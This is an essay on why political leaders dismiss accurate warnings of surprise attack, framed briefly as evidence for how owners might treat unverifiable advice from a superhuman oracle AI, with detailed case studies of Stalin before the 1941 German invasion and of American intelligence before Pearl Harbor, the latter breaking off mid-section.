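# Why leaders dismiss accurate warnings of surprise attack, and what this suggests about advice from a superhuman AI

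## The path from a warning to a decision

A surprise attack catches the victim's forces unprepared because its leaders did not expect the attack at all, or did not expect its timing, place or form. Examples include the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor that December, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973 and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 surprised several European governments, though not the American one.

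Studies of the German invasion, the Chinese attack in Korea and the 1973 war found that the victims had reliable intelligence but misread it, whereas earlier writers had mostly supposed that victims lacked information. Avner Barnea describes this change in *Strategic Surprise*, an exchange with Azar Gat that the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv published in 2025. Gat counts about a dozen attempts by states to open a war by surprise in the twentieth century, and he finds that all of them succeeded. This success rate is unexpected because an invading army has to move men, fuel and ammunition to a border that the other side is usually watching. Richard Betts, in *Surprise Attack*, blames political leaders, who he says do not believe the warnings that intelligence services give them.

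The same problem could arise for an oracle AI, which answers questions but takes no action itself. Its owner benefits only by acting on its answers. Suppose its advice is superhuman, meaning that it judges the matter better than any human expert and no human can fully check its reasoning. Its most valuable answers will often be the ones that contradict what the owner already believes, and the owner may well reject them. An intelligence service is in a similar position with a government. It may know things that the leader does not, but it cannot order a mobilisation, and the leader often cannot retrace its reasoning. The history of surprise attack is therefore some indirect evidence of how people in power treat correct advice that they cannot check.

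### Terms

A warning is a message, sent to someone who can respond, that an attack is likely. Practitioners have struggled to agree on what the word covers. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a planning session at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes discussing what would count as an unmistakable sign of coming war and, if anything, ended further apart than they began. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found similar disagreement in the literature. Some writers distinguish "strategic" from "tactical" warning by how close the attack is, others by the rank of the official who receives the message. Jack Davis, in *Strategic Warning*, distinguished them by content, with strategic warning covering dangers in broad terms and tactical warning covering specific threats.

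Davis's two classes are, in plainer terms, general and specific warnings. A general warning is that war is near. On 27 November 1941, for example, the US Navy told its commanders that Japan seemed ready for a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". A specific warning includes at least some of where, when and how the attack will come. Eleven months before that message, according to Copple, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch had written from Hawaii that Japan's first blow against the United States would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor, but he had no date.

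A signal is information that points to the coming attack, such as the field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border in February 2022. Signals arrive mixed with noise, which is information that is irrelevant or false, or that points elsewhere. Both terms entered the field with Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. Accurate information can also be noise. For a commander in Hawaii in 1941, evidence of a Japanese move against British Malaya was noise, even though Japan did attack Malaya.

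Before the event, people separate the two mostly by relying on a governing assumption, a belief about what the enemy will or will not do, to interpret new reports. In 1973 Israeli intelligence held that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt. Israelis call this belief "the Concept". It failed them badly, but nobody can do without such assumptions, because a report of tanks moving means little until someone has an idea of what the tanks are for.

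A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by an attack, either because the warning was mistaken or because the enemy changed plans. Egypt had held yearly exercises beside the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, and an analyst who warned that an exercise before 1973 was the start of a war would have raised a false alarm. Deception is an enemy's effort to make the victim believe something false about the attack. Egypt meant the exercises to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops at the canal, and it sent some of its reservists home two days before it attacked. The 1973 exercise was cover for an invasion, and Copple writes that senior Israeli officers realized this only on 5 October, the day before the war.

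### Five points of failure

Between an event in the enemy's camp and an order in one's own, a warning can fail at five points:

1. Collection: nobody gathers the information.
2. Recognition: someone gathers it, but nobody sees what it means.
3. Transmission: someone sees what it means, but the message does not go up.
4. Belief: the message reaches the leader, who does not believe it.
5. Response: the leader believes it and does not act on it.

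Other scholars divide the path differently. Thomas Mahnken's chain, which Copple uses, has four links: a service collects evidence of the enemy's action or misses it, analysts interpret it rightly or wrongly, decision-makers choose whether to act, and their action is correct or not. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) uses three dimensions: analysis, communication through the organisation, and reception by politicians. Mahnken's chain has no separate link for a report that is held up before it reaches decision-makers. Ikani's political dimension includes both leaders who disbelieve a warning and those who believe it but are unwilling to act on it. An explanation of why leaders dismiss accurate warnings has to distinguish between these cases.

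Intelligence collection often fails because services look mainly for threats they already know about. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, calls this the streetlight effect. A service asks for information about known threats, receives it, and becomes more confident that those are the threats that matter. Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, notes that before September 2001 American intelligence had issued no requirement to collect information on hijacked airliners as weapons. He calls this kind of surprise "fundamental", because nobody had considered the scenario. In a "situational" surprise, the victim knows the enemy but thinks an attack is improbable in the circumstances. He classes Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and the Hamas attack as situational, though he thinks the Hamas attack looked fundamental. That seems right about the identity of the enemy, but it slightly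 oversimplifies Pearl Harbor, where some of the decisive information was missing. The Japanese carriers kept radio silence on their way to Hawaii, and the Navy's intelligence staff there supposed they were still in home waters.

A failure of recognition happens when people have the evidence but misread it. At 7:02 on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, an Army radar on Oahu picked up the incoming aircraft, and the officer on duty took them for American bombers due from the mainland. The Israeli failure in 1973 developed more slowly. Egypt's Soviet-style doctrine called for opening a war by bombing the enemy's air force, so the head of Israeli military intelligence watched Egypt's airfields closely. But Egypt had dropped that plan and intended to send ground forces across the Suez Canal first.

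A warning can fail to reach a leader because of secrecy, rivalry or delay. In Hawaii the Army's intelligence section never received the Navy's warning of 27 November, because commanders had orders to protect the source by telling as few people as possible. Even an analyst with access to the leader has to decide when to speak. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper that returns to Pearl Harbor, treats this as a decision problem in which the analyst can alert the leader now on thin evidence or wait to learn more while the time for a response runs out. Officials sometimes withhold information. In *Sudden Attack*, a review of a book by the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, David Siman-Tov reports Bar-Joseph's charge that the head of military intelligence misled Israel's political leaders in 1973 by not telling them that he had left certain "special measures" for gathering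 intelligence switched off. If the charge is right, the leaders were reassured by a lack of warnings from measures that were not operating.

Strictly speaking, a leader dismisses a warning only by failing to believe it. The French and German governments did this in early 2022, when American officials told them repeatedly that Russia would invade Ukraine. Ikani reports that they remained unconvinced partly because they remembered what American intelligence had claimed about Iraq two decades before. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, supposedly expressed the leader's view this way: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Proctor quotes this remark and describes the dilemma it creates for the adviser. Most writers on the subject hold that a warning succeeds only if it persuades, but Western intelligence services also hold that they should inform leaders without recommending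 policy. Analysts who simplify a finding to get it believed may also make it less accurate.

The last point, response, concerns leaders who accept that an attack may well come but still hold back. Israel's ministers in 1973 had reason to fear that calling up the reserves would damage the economy and might even bring on the war. Acting can also put a leader's career at risk. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a leader who acts on a warning that proves wrong faces visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a correct one spreads across the whole system. But holding back is not always an error. Proctor notes that the US Defense Department's handbook on warning counts a warning as successful if it enables a decision, including a decision to do nothing.

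It is hard to tell from outside whether a leader disbelieved a warning or believed it and chose not to act. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, later insisted that the Soviet leaders had known war was coming and had disregarded the warnings so as not to give Hitler an excuse to attack sooner. On his account, the failure of 1941 was one of response, or no failure at all. But a leader who dreads the response also has a motive to disbelieve the warning, and after a disaster it is less embarrassing to claim a deliberate choice than to admit being fooled. Leaders' actions at the time are better evidence than their later explanations, but even actions can mislead, because a leader can partly believe a warning. Before the 1973 war, Israel raised its force on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 tanks while its military intelligence still judged that Syria was not heading for war. Gat thinks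 the Golan would have fallen without the extra tanks and the call-up of reserves on the last morning.

The phrase "they ignored the warnings" explains little because it could describe any of these failures. Israeli officials had Hamas's attack plan more than a year before October 2023 and judged it "totally imaginative", a phrase Copple quotes. That was a failure of recognition inside the intelligence system, and it doesn't establish what the prime minister knew or believed. Explaining an attack requires finding where the warning stopped, and a single attack may involve failures at several points.

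### Hindsight

Once an attack has happened, everyone knows which reports were true. Suppose an intelligence service files 400 reports on a hostile neighbour in three months, and 20 of them point to the attack that comes. An inquiry will publish those 20 in date order, and readers will wonder how anyone could have missed them. The other 380 stay in the files, though some may have pointed just as plainly to another date, another target or no attack at all. A count of ignored warnings therefore overstates how clear the situation was at the time, and is of little use without a count of the other reports.

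Hindsight also affects which cases people study. Governments hold inquiries after a surprise attack, but those that heeded a warning in time often can't prove that an attack was coming. If a country mobilises and the enemy calls off the invasion, the record shows a warning and no war. Ikani cites an earlier scholar's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". Gat's dozen out of a dozen may be skewed in the same way, because he counts wars that a state tried to open by surprise, and a state that finds its target ready may never try.

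Siman-Tov makes a related criticism of Bar-Joseph, who traces most of the surprises in his book to one or two people who held on to a belief after it had stopped being true. Bar-Joseph attributes this to their characters, such as Stalin's paranoia or the arrogance of the Israeli intelligence chief. But it is easy to find a character flaw that fits once the outcome is known. Stalin had the same character after the invasion, when he began to listen to his intelligence services, and other people with such traits have judged intelligence well.

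This changes what counts as evidence against the leaders, though it doesn't clear them of blame. A document from before the attack that sets out the danger and gives reasons is much stronger evidence than a list that an inquiry drew up afterwards. Bloch's memorandum is such a document, but to weigh it properly we would still want to know how many other memoranda from those years named other targets with equal confidence.

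### When a warning counts as accurate

The Navy's warning of 27 November 1941 was right that Japan was about to attack, but it did not mention Hawaii. Bloch had warned about Hawaii almost a year before the attack, too early to put anyone on alert for a particular week. Together the two warnings come close to describing the attack, but they are combined in hindsight. It is fairer to judge each warning by what it would have led a sensible reader to prepare for.

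Even an accurate warning helps little if it arrives too late for the victim to do anything useful. By the time the last messages about a Japanese attack were on their way to Hawaii, effective action may no longer have been possible. The enemy can also change the date of an attack, so a warning that correctly names the planned day will look like a false alarm if the enemy then postpones.

Judging a warning also means looking at its grounds. Ikani quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that people can be right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones. An officer who predicts war every autumn deserves no credit for being right in the autumn when war comes. One useful check is whether the same person would have given the same warning if no attack had been coming. The American warnings of 2022 pass this check better than most. They described the coming invasion in great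 detail, and the government that received them had reason to think they rested on more than habit. A warning can also succeed without preventing the attack. Ikani classes the American effort as a success because the Biden administration received the warning in time, understood it and accepted it, even though the invasion went ahead.

A leader who receives a warning often cannot tell whether it rests on good grounds, because the intelligence service may withhold them to protect its source. Historians with access to the archives can usually work out later whether an accurate warning was well founded or lucky.

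## Stalin and the German invasion, 1941

Few leaders have had as much warning of an attack as Joseph Stalin had before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of the retired CIA officer David Murphy's book of the same name, cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Stalin had signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in August 1939, and until the evening before the invasion he treated nearly every report that Hitler meant to break it as disinformation or provocation. Since the 1990s Russian archives have released enough of these reports to show what he read, and many of them are less clear than the count of 87 suggests.

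### What reached Moscow

In *Stalin's Missed Chance*, the Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov writes that at least five Soviet organisations gathered intelligence abroad. The two that matter most here are the army's intelligence directorate and the foreign intelligence branch of the state security service. Ivan Proskurov ran the army directorate until July 1940, and Filipp Golikov ran it after him. Pavel Fitin ran the foreign intelligence branch under the commissar Vsevolod Merkulov.

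Proskurov warned on 6 June 1940 that Germany would begin preparing to invade the Soviet Union as soon as France surrendered. He was right, but Hitler does not seem to have told his generals to plan such a war until July, so Proskurov was forecasting from the general situation. Winston Churchill was likewise judging by the balance of power in Europe when he sent Stafford Cripps to Moscow as ambassador that year. War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake* notes that Churchill had no evidence yet of a planned invasion.

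On 29 December 1940, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin sent the first report of an actual German decision. He wrote that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March 1941. Hitler had signed the plan for Operation Barbarossa eleven days earlier, so the attaché's source had real information. When Moscow asked for more, the source, who had not seen the document himself, added that the Germans expected to defeat Britain in the spring and then be free to act in the east. Meltyukhov points out that this was false. Hitler's directive called for defeating the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain was over, with preparations complete by 15 May. Stalin's best early warning therefore included the assumption that Germany would defeat Britain first, which later led him to dismiss the other warnings.

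In the spring the evidence became physical. German reconnaissance aircraft had been photographing Soviet airfields since February, and on 15 April a Soviet fighter forced one of them down near Rovno in Ukraine. The crew tried to blow it up, but Soviet investigators recovered cameras, exposed film and scraps of maps, as Vasily Khristoforov recounts in *The First Days of the War in Documents of the FSB Central Archive*. On 12 June Lavrenty Beria, the interior commissar, informed the leadership that 185 German aircraft had crossed the border since October, 91 of them since the beginning of May. Agents, meanwhile, were reporting on intentions. In early April state security learned that the German air staff had settled its plan of attack. On 25 April General Tupikov, the attaché in Berlin, wrote that Germany counted the Soviet Union as its next enemy and that the clash would come within the year,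 according to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*

Foreign governments also sent warnings. In March the American under-secretary of state, Sumner Welles, told the Soviet ambassador in Washington about German plans to attack, and in April Churchill sent Stalin a short message about German armour moving towards southern Poland. The German ambassador in Moscow, Count Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, opposed the war, and in May he hinted to a Soviet colleague that relations had become dangerous and that Stalin ought to write to Hitler. Steury calls this warning "nothing short of bizarre". By one later account, Stalin told his colleagues that disinformation had now reached the level of ambassadors.

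Richard Sorge, a Soviet agent in Tokyo who had the confidence of the German embassy, wrote in May that war might begin at the end of the month, and later that it would begin in the second half of June. On 4 June the Soviet envoy in Budapest reported a conversation with his Slovak colleague about German preparations, in a cable catalogued in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. On 16 June military intelligence received a cable from Berlin reporting that officers at the high command kept talking of an attack between 22 and 25 June, that propaganda for the Russian territories was ready, and that Finland and Romania would join in. Two days later Merkulov reported that German embassy staff in Moscow were sending their wives, children and luggage home. Vladimir Tomsinov (2025) prints both messages in *A. Ya. Vyshinsky and the Soviet Doctrine of International Law*. The deputy head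 of intelligence in the Baltic military district later wrote that his staff had the date and approximate hour of the attack three or four days ahead.

### What the figure of 87 includes

A count of this kind gives the same weight to a diplomat's gossip, a photograph of a railway yard and a report from inside the German air staff. The total also depends on who is counting. A speaker at *Codebreaking and Espionage*, an event of the Pritzker Military Museum & Library, recalled a book that had gathered about 150 warning indicators. Russian archivists have declassified 95 messages about German troop concentrations from military intelligence alone.

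Steury thinks Murphy is too ready to count any possible sign of invasion as a warning. German troop movements in July 1940 did not necessarily mean an attack on the Soviet Union, nor did Hitler's visit to the Baltic coast in May 1941 to see two battleships. Meltyukhov objects more broadly that the editors of the published documents picked reports that events had confirmed, often to show that the agents had done their job and that Stalin had failed to listen. The less reliable reports stayed in the archive. Judging the figure of 87 therefore requires a count of the other reports, which is missing.

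The warnings were not independent either. Several agents were repeating talk from German offices, and German officials were spreading some of it on purpose. If all 87 reports had come from one source, together they would have been only slightly stronger evidence than a single report.

### Why Stalin thought the warnings were false

Stalin assumed that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union before settling with Britain. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts. In mid-June Stalin told his chief of staff, Georgy Zhukov, that Germany was "up to its ears" in the war in the West and that Hitler would not risk opening another front. On this assumption, anyone who warned that Germany would attack that spring, while Britain was still fighting, had to be mistaken or lying.

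Stalin also expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum before attacking. Hitler had made demands on Czechoslovakia and Poland before he moved against them, so the German troops on the Soviet border, whose presence nobody could deny, could be explained as a means of extorting grain, oil or territory. Others expected this too. On 18 June Cripps, by then back in London, told the Soviet ambassador Ivan Maisky that most of the British government expected Hitler to offer Stalin a choice between large concessions and war within two or three weeks, though Cripps himself thought Hitler would simply attack. Tomsinov shows that the Soviet leaders were still probing for talks. On 14 June the newspapers printed a denial of the war rumours by TASS, the state news agency, and the deputy foreign commissar Andrei Vyshinsky met Schulenburg the same day. Vyshinsky noted that the ambassador had not mentioned the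 denial. Even on 21 June Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign commissar, told a worried colleague that a "major game" was under way.

Britain had an obvious interest in drawing the Soviet Union into the war. Churchill's first approach, in 1940, was the sort of warning that a British government would have sent whether or not Germany was planning anything. In April 1941 Cripps hinted to the Soviet government that Britain might one day be tempted to make peace with Germany, and on 10 May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland on a peace mission of his own. Stalin suspected that London was bargaining with Berlin at his expense. On 16 June the British Foreign Office gave Maisky detailed figures, putting 115 German divisions along the Soviet frontiers, but their accuracy did little to help. Golikov's officers had already counted 107 in early May, so the British had told Stalin little that was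 new about the troops, and he knew that Britain would gain if he reacted to them.

Finally, Stalin feared that mobilising might provoke a German attack. In 1914 Germany had answered Russian mobilisation with a declaration of war, and he thought Hitler, or German generals acting without him, might want a pretext. On this view, a German aircraft over a Soviet airfield could be a deliberate provocation, and the right response was to hold fire. Steury describes Soviet commanders letting German aircraft fly deep into the country and German soldiers cross the border to gather intelligence. Ivan Bagramian, then head of operations in the Kiev military district, wrote after the war that the General Staff forbade him to move covering forces up early, so as "not to provoke the war".

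Together, these beliefs could explain away almost any warning. Stalin could interpret the troop trains as pressure ahead of an ultimatum, a German informer who said otherwise as a plant, and information from London as intrigue. Steury observes that once Stalin suspected a conspiracy to deceive him, the slightest ambiguity in a report or hint of an ulterior motive convinced him that the conspiracy was larger than he had thought. A better-informed source would not have overcome this suspicion, because a good plant also looks well informed.

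### Golikov's summary and Merkulov's report

Golikov's summary of 20 March 1941 went to the whole leadership. He began by saying that most reports of war in the spring came from British and American sources, whose aim was to damage relations between Moscow and Berlin. He then set out what agents had reported, including one version of the German plan in which three army groups would strike towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. The Germans did this in June, although Golikov's informant had assigned the field marshals to the wrong groups. He also included a report from Berlin that the attack would come between 15 May and 15 June. Yet he concluded that Germany would most probably attack the Soviet Union only after it had beaten Britain or made an honourable peace with it. He dismissed claims that war was inevitable that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence.

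According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, Golikov did whatever he could to reinforce Stalin's views. In his defense, his summary described three variants of an attack, and only one of them was right, as Military Review notes. Meltyukhov adds that other items, about negotiations between Britain and Germany, seemed to support Golikov's conclusion. Nobody in March could have known which items to discard. But such mixed evidence justified saying that German intentions were uncertain, and Golikov instead made a definite forecast that matched what Stalin already believed.

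Merkulov's report of 17 June contained much less noise. Its source was Harro Schulze-Boysen, an anti-Nazi officer in the German Air Ministry whose Soviet code name was "Starshina". He reported that Germany had completed all its preparations and could attack at any time. Stalin wrote on the report, in obscene language, that Merkulov could send his "source" to his mother, and called the man a disinformer.

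Fitin described that day's meeting in a 1970 memoir, published in translation as Fitin (2015), *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*. Stalin did not offer his visitors a seat. He paced, smoked his pipe and asked what kind of man had supplied the information. Fitin replied that he was a German who shared their political convictions, worked in the Air Ministry and was very well informed, and that they had no reason to doubt him. After a long pause, Stalin said "Disinformation!" and told them they could go.

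Stalin's question was sensible, but the answer could not have told him whether the report was true. An honest agent can pass on a lie that his own staff has planted, and the Air Ministry would have been a good place to plant one. Some of the details were also wrong. Schulze-Boysen listed a power station on the Svir river and several Moscow factories as the first targets, whereas the German air force attacked airfields first. But Stalin did not ask how to check the report, or what harm could come from acting as if it were true. Merkulov and Fitin did cable Berlin for immediate verification, but they had no answer by the time Germany attacked.

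Fitin's memoir also calls for some caution. He recalled that the message from Berlin had named 22 June, but Merkulov's written report gives no date, and Fitin was writing almost thirty years later for an anniversary of his service.

### Proskurov, Golikov and Fitin

Steury, following Murphy, compares the careers of the three intelligence chiefs. Proskurov insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and Stalin had him shot in October 1941. Golikov suppressed or altered reports that conflicted with what Stalin believed, and prospered. Fitin, whose agents reported on Barbarossa up to the last day, kept his post throughout the war and fell into disgrace afterwards.

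The comparison doesn't show that Stalin killed people for predicting the German attack. Proskurov had made enemies by criticising the army's readiness for its war with Finland, and then by refusing to accept that bad intelligence had caused the failures there. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940 at least as much for this as for anything he had written about Germany. The police arrested him five days after the invasion, along with other senior officers. Golikov did report the German build-up, including the rising number of divisions.

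Subordinates could see the danger of displeasing Stalin without knowing exactly why Proskurov had fallen. Several of Golikov's predecessors had been executed, and in 1938 and 1939 the security service had recalled almost all its heads of station from abroad and punished many of them. Fitin rose quickly because of this purge, joining the service in October 1938 and running foreign intelligence by the following May. When he went to see Stalin, he knew that one displeasing answer could put any of them in "quite an unenviable position".

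People in such a position can still pass on facts, but they find it much harder to argue for an unwelcome conclusion. Golikov attached a comforting judgment to alarming evidence. Maisky did something similar in London, where he usually added sceptical remarks to the British warnings he sent on. When he reported Cripps's prediction of war in June, he added that he had objected to it and had partly even ridiculed it. According to Tomsinov, only the British figures of 16 June shook him enough to leave the scepticism out. Stalin therefore saw a great deal of accurate information, much of it with a note from a frightened or cautious subordinate explaining why it need not worry him. He could mistake those notes for independent agreement, when his subordinates were partly repeating his own opinion.

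Fitin had stood up for his source, but Stalin's anger made even him wonder whether the agent had been mistaken. He left the Kremlin with that doubt and still had it at dawn on the day of the invasion.

### The German deception and Whaley's thesis

The Germans could not hide more than a hundred divisions, so they spread false explanations for them. One was that the troops had moved east to rest out of reach of British bombers and to disguise preparations for a landing in England. Most of the strike aircraft stayed in the West until the last days, which Khristoforov interprets as a way to make an invasion of Britain still seem likely. The other explanation was that the troops were there to back up an ultimatum. According to an essay reposted by Weapons and Warfare, German disinformation filled Soviet files with reports of coming blackmail as well as reports of coming war. If Germany was planning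 blackmail, the reports of war could be wrong.

In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Barton Whaley attributed the surprise mainly to deliberate German deception. *Book Reviews : Codeword Barbarossa* contrasts this view with earlier accounts, some of which had blamed incompetent Soviet intelligence or Stalin's refusal to listen. In Whaley's account, the Germans offered Stalin a clear false story, that Hitler would make demands before he fought, which explained the troops, the rumours and the foreign warnings all at once. A leader who is merely confused may put his army on alert to be safe, but one who believes a story like that feels certain and sees no need to take precautions.

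Whaley lacked the kind of Soviet documents that Murphy could use, and they only partly support Whaley's account. The intelligence Stalin read was confusing as well as misleading. Meltyukhov thinks its contradictions disoriented the Soviet leadership, and that Moscow's analytical staffs were too weak to filter out German disinformation. He thinks some of that disinformation came through Sorge, who got his information from a German embassy that Berlin was also misleading. Still, Whaley's and Meltyukhov's accounts fit together fairly well. The ultimatum story was attractive because it made sense of reports that otherwise conflicted, and the Germans could easily convince Stalin of it because he already believed most of it.

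Murphy also cites two secret letters from Hitler to Stalin that he found in Russian publications. In them Hitler says the troops are in the east because of the British bombing and the planned landing, and promises "on my honor as a head of state" that he will not attack. Some historians doubt that the letters are genuine. Steury finds them hard to dismiss outright, and says that, if real, they deepen the paradox that Stalin, who trusted no one, trusted Hitler. The letters are not needed to explain the surprise, because even without trusting Hitler's word, Stalin could have concluded from his beliefs about Hitler's interests that Hitler would not attack.

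### Dates that passed without an attack

By June 1941 Stalin had already lived through several predicted dates.

| When reported | By whom | Predicted start of the war |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1940 | Military attaché, Berlin | March 1941 |
| 4 January 1941 | Same source, on being asked again | Spring 1941 |
| 20 March | Golikov, citing Berlin | Between 15 May and 15 June |
| 19 May | Sorge, Tokyo | End of May, or perhaps not that year |
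| 30 May | Sorge, Tokyo | Second half of June |
| 16 June | Military intelligence, Berlin | 22 to 25 June |
| 21 June | Cripps, London | 29 June |

Some of these warnings were false alarms only because Hitler postponed the attack after deciding to invade Yugoslavia and Greece. His directive had called for preparations to be complete by 15 May. He did not settle on 22 June until about the end of April, so no agent could have known the true date before then.

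Even someone who was sure of the attack could get its date wrong, as Cripps did. On 21 June he told Maisky that he had expected it that weekend, on the 22nd, but that Hitler had apparently postponed it to the following Sunday. Maisky replied that he still considered an attack very unlikely. Maisky's detailed cable about the conversation gave the date as 29 June and didn't mention the 22nd. According to Tomsinov, it is marked 11:00 on 22 June, several hours after the war began.

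Stalin could reasonably trust each new invasion date less after earlier ones had proved wrong, but he had less reason to relax about the attack itself, because the German force kept growing as they passed. Golikov had reported the rise from 70 divisions to 107. Someone who followed the troops and paid little attention to the dates would have become more worried each month.

### Was Stalin simply irrational?

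Official Soviet explanations changed with the politics. Meltyukhov points out that historians blamed Stalin under Khrushchev and contradictory intelligence under Brezhnev. The Israeli historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, as summarised by Steury, argues that Stalin wanted to use the peace to rebuild an army that his purges had wrecked, and meanwhile placed troops on the border as a show of force to deter Hitler. From May, the Soviet Union moved several armies west from the interior and called up some 800,000 reservists under the name of training. These precautions suggest that Stalin saw at least some danger.

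Stalin also understood Germany's interests better than Hitler did. Invading the Soviet Union while Britain was undefeated was a mistake that destroyed Germany, and Stalin assumed that Hitler could see this. But Hitler's intelligence services had badly underestimated Soviet strength. In the summer of 1942 he admitted to the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who had told him the Russians had 35,000 tanks. Soviet military intelligence, meanwhile, overestimated German strength. In late 1938 it estimated that Germany had 7,300 tanks, but eight months later the real figure was 3,474. On 1 June 1941 it placed about 120 German divisions opposite the Soviet Union and roughly as many against Britain. If that had been true, the army in the east would have looked less like Germany's main effort.

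So there were good reasons to doubt the warnings, and most of what Stalin believed was not irrational. Meltyukhov concludes that Soviet intelligence could not give its leaders an unambiguous answer about German intentions. Steury, despite his reservations about individual reports, concludes that the services did their job well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring them. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the services had not proved that Germany would attack but had delivered far more than enough to justify an alert. Stalin demanded as much proof for precautions such as dispersing aircraft, which would hardly have given Hitler a pretext, as he should have needed to start a war. The border districts did have instructions to camouflage their airfields, but the deadline was 1 July, after the invasion had begun.

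Deception had given Stalin reason to distrust his sources, but he caused the other serious fault himself. His use of terror left him without people who could have told him when his distrust had gone too far.

Most historians reject the claim that Stalin was preparing his own attack on Germany. The Soviet defector Viktor Suvorov made it famous in the 1980s and gave the planned date as 6 July 1941, though Gabriel Gorodetsky (1989), in *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion*, notes that German authors had published similar interpretations earlier to little notice. Meltyukhov rejects Suvorov's date as unfounded but defends a version of the thesis. He argues that Soviet war plans were mainly offensive and that the army could have been ready to strike no earlier than 15 July, but concedes that parts of this are a working hypothesis. Zhukov's staff drafted a proposal for a pre-emptive strike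 in May, but no document shows that Stalin approved it. Vadim Myakota and Sergei Kudryashov (2025), in *Soviet Plans for Responding to Germany's Military Preparations*, find that the plans of that spring were working drafts that the government never turned into directives. Schulenburg, who watched Stalin closely, wrote in a dispatch reprinted by RHGA, a Russian academy, that he was "firmly convinced" Stalin meant to keep his country out of a conflict with Germany. Even if the claim were true, it would not explain the surprise, because a government planning to attack in July would still have had good reason to want to know that its enemy would attack in June.

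### The last night

On the evening of 21 June Stalin met his senior colleagues in the Kremlin. Tomsinov reconstructs the meeting from the visitors' log. Molotov arrived at 18:27, most of the others at 19:05, and Zhukov at 20:50. At about half past nine, less than six hours before the invasion, Molotov went to his own office to receive Schulenburg. Molotov was still trying to find out what Germany wanted. He handed over a complaint about German overflights and asked why embassy staff were leaving and why Germany had not published the TASS statement. Schulenburg admitted that these were fair questions but said that Berlin told him nothing.

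A German soldier, Alfred Liskov, swam across the river Bug and told his interrogators that the attack would begin at dawn, according to the Orlova Center's summary of the declassified papers. Stalin now agreed to a directive, which Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, sent to the border districts around half past midnight. They warned of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June and ordered the troops to full readiness, with aircraft dispersed and camouflaged before dawn. But they also told commanders not to give in to provocations that might cause serious complications, and forbade any further measures without special orders. Officers who read the directive in time had to decide whether the first shots were an invasion or a provocation, and many units did not receive it before the shooting began.

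The Baltic district's air force had been preparing since 19 June. At about three in the morning on 22 June, it received an order for full readiness and immediate take-off. Half an hour later the district commander cancelled the order because he thought the Germans might be staging a provocation. Khristoforov takes this from the criminal file of the district's air commander, whose units lost 133 aircraft that day. Across the whole front the Soviet air force lost about 1,200 aircraft, 900 of them on the ground.

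## Pearl Harbor, 1941

Stalin disbelieved dozens of reports that Germany was about to attack, some with nearly the right date. American leaders in late 1941, by contrast, believed that Japan would attack within days and told their commanders so, but no known report to them named both Pearl Harbor and 7 December. In *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, a review for the US Defense Department, Dorn (1995) finds that by late November civilian and military leaders thought conflict was imminent and were unsure only when and where it would begin.

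Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning with more than 300 aircraft from six carriers. According to the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), the raid caused 3,435 American casualties in under two hours and destroyed or badly damaged eight battleships and 188 planes. Japan lost 29 planes and five midget submarines.

### What the Americans had

American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic cables, a source they called Magic. In November the cables showed the talks in Washington breaking down. Tokyo gave its negotiators a deadline of the 25th and then moved it to the 29th. On 6 December it began sending a final note in fourteen parts. When Roosevelt read the intercept, he said in effect that it meant war. But the cables contained only what Tokyo chose to tell its diplomats. Officers carried the orders for the attack by hand, and the historian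 David Kahn points out in The New York Review of Books that no Japanese agency ever sent a radio message mentioning an attack on Pearl Harbor by name.

The closest thing to an attack time in the Magic decrypts was an instruction to deliver the note at one o'clock on Sunday afternoon, Washington time. That was half past seven in the morning in Hawaii and the middle of the night off Malaya, where Japan was about to land troops.

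One group of intercepts did concern Pearl Harbor directly. Japan's consulate in Honolulu had long reported on the fleet's movements, and in September Tokyo asked for more detail. According to ibiblio's *Pearl Harbor*, part of an online archive of the inquiries, Tokyo divided the harbour into areas and asked which warships were at anchor and which were tied up at wharves, buoys and docks. In hindsight this looks like a bombing plan. A few officers in Washington saw it at the time, and Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, later explained that the Japanese had an almost insatiable appetite for detail. They were collecting it elsewhere too. Of the ship-movement messages that the Americans deciphered between 1 August and 6 December, Kahn counts 59 about the Philippines, 23 about the Panama Canal and 20 about Pearl Harbor, so someone judging by volume would have expected an attack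 on the Philippines.

The Americans also intercepted messages that they did not read in time. On 6 December the consulate listed nine battleships at anchor and added that the fleet did not appear to be flying any air reconnaissance. The translation is dated 8 December, the day after the attack (ibiblio, 1941).

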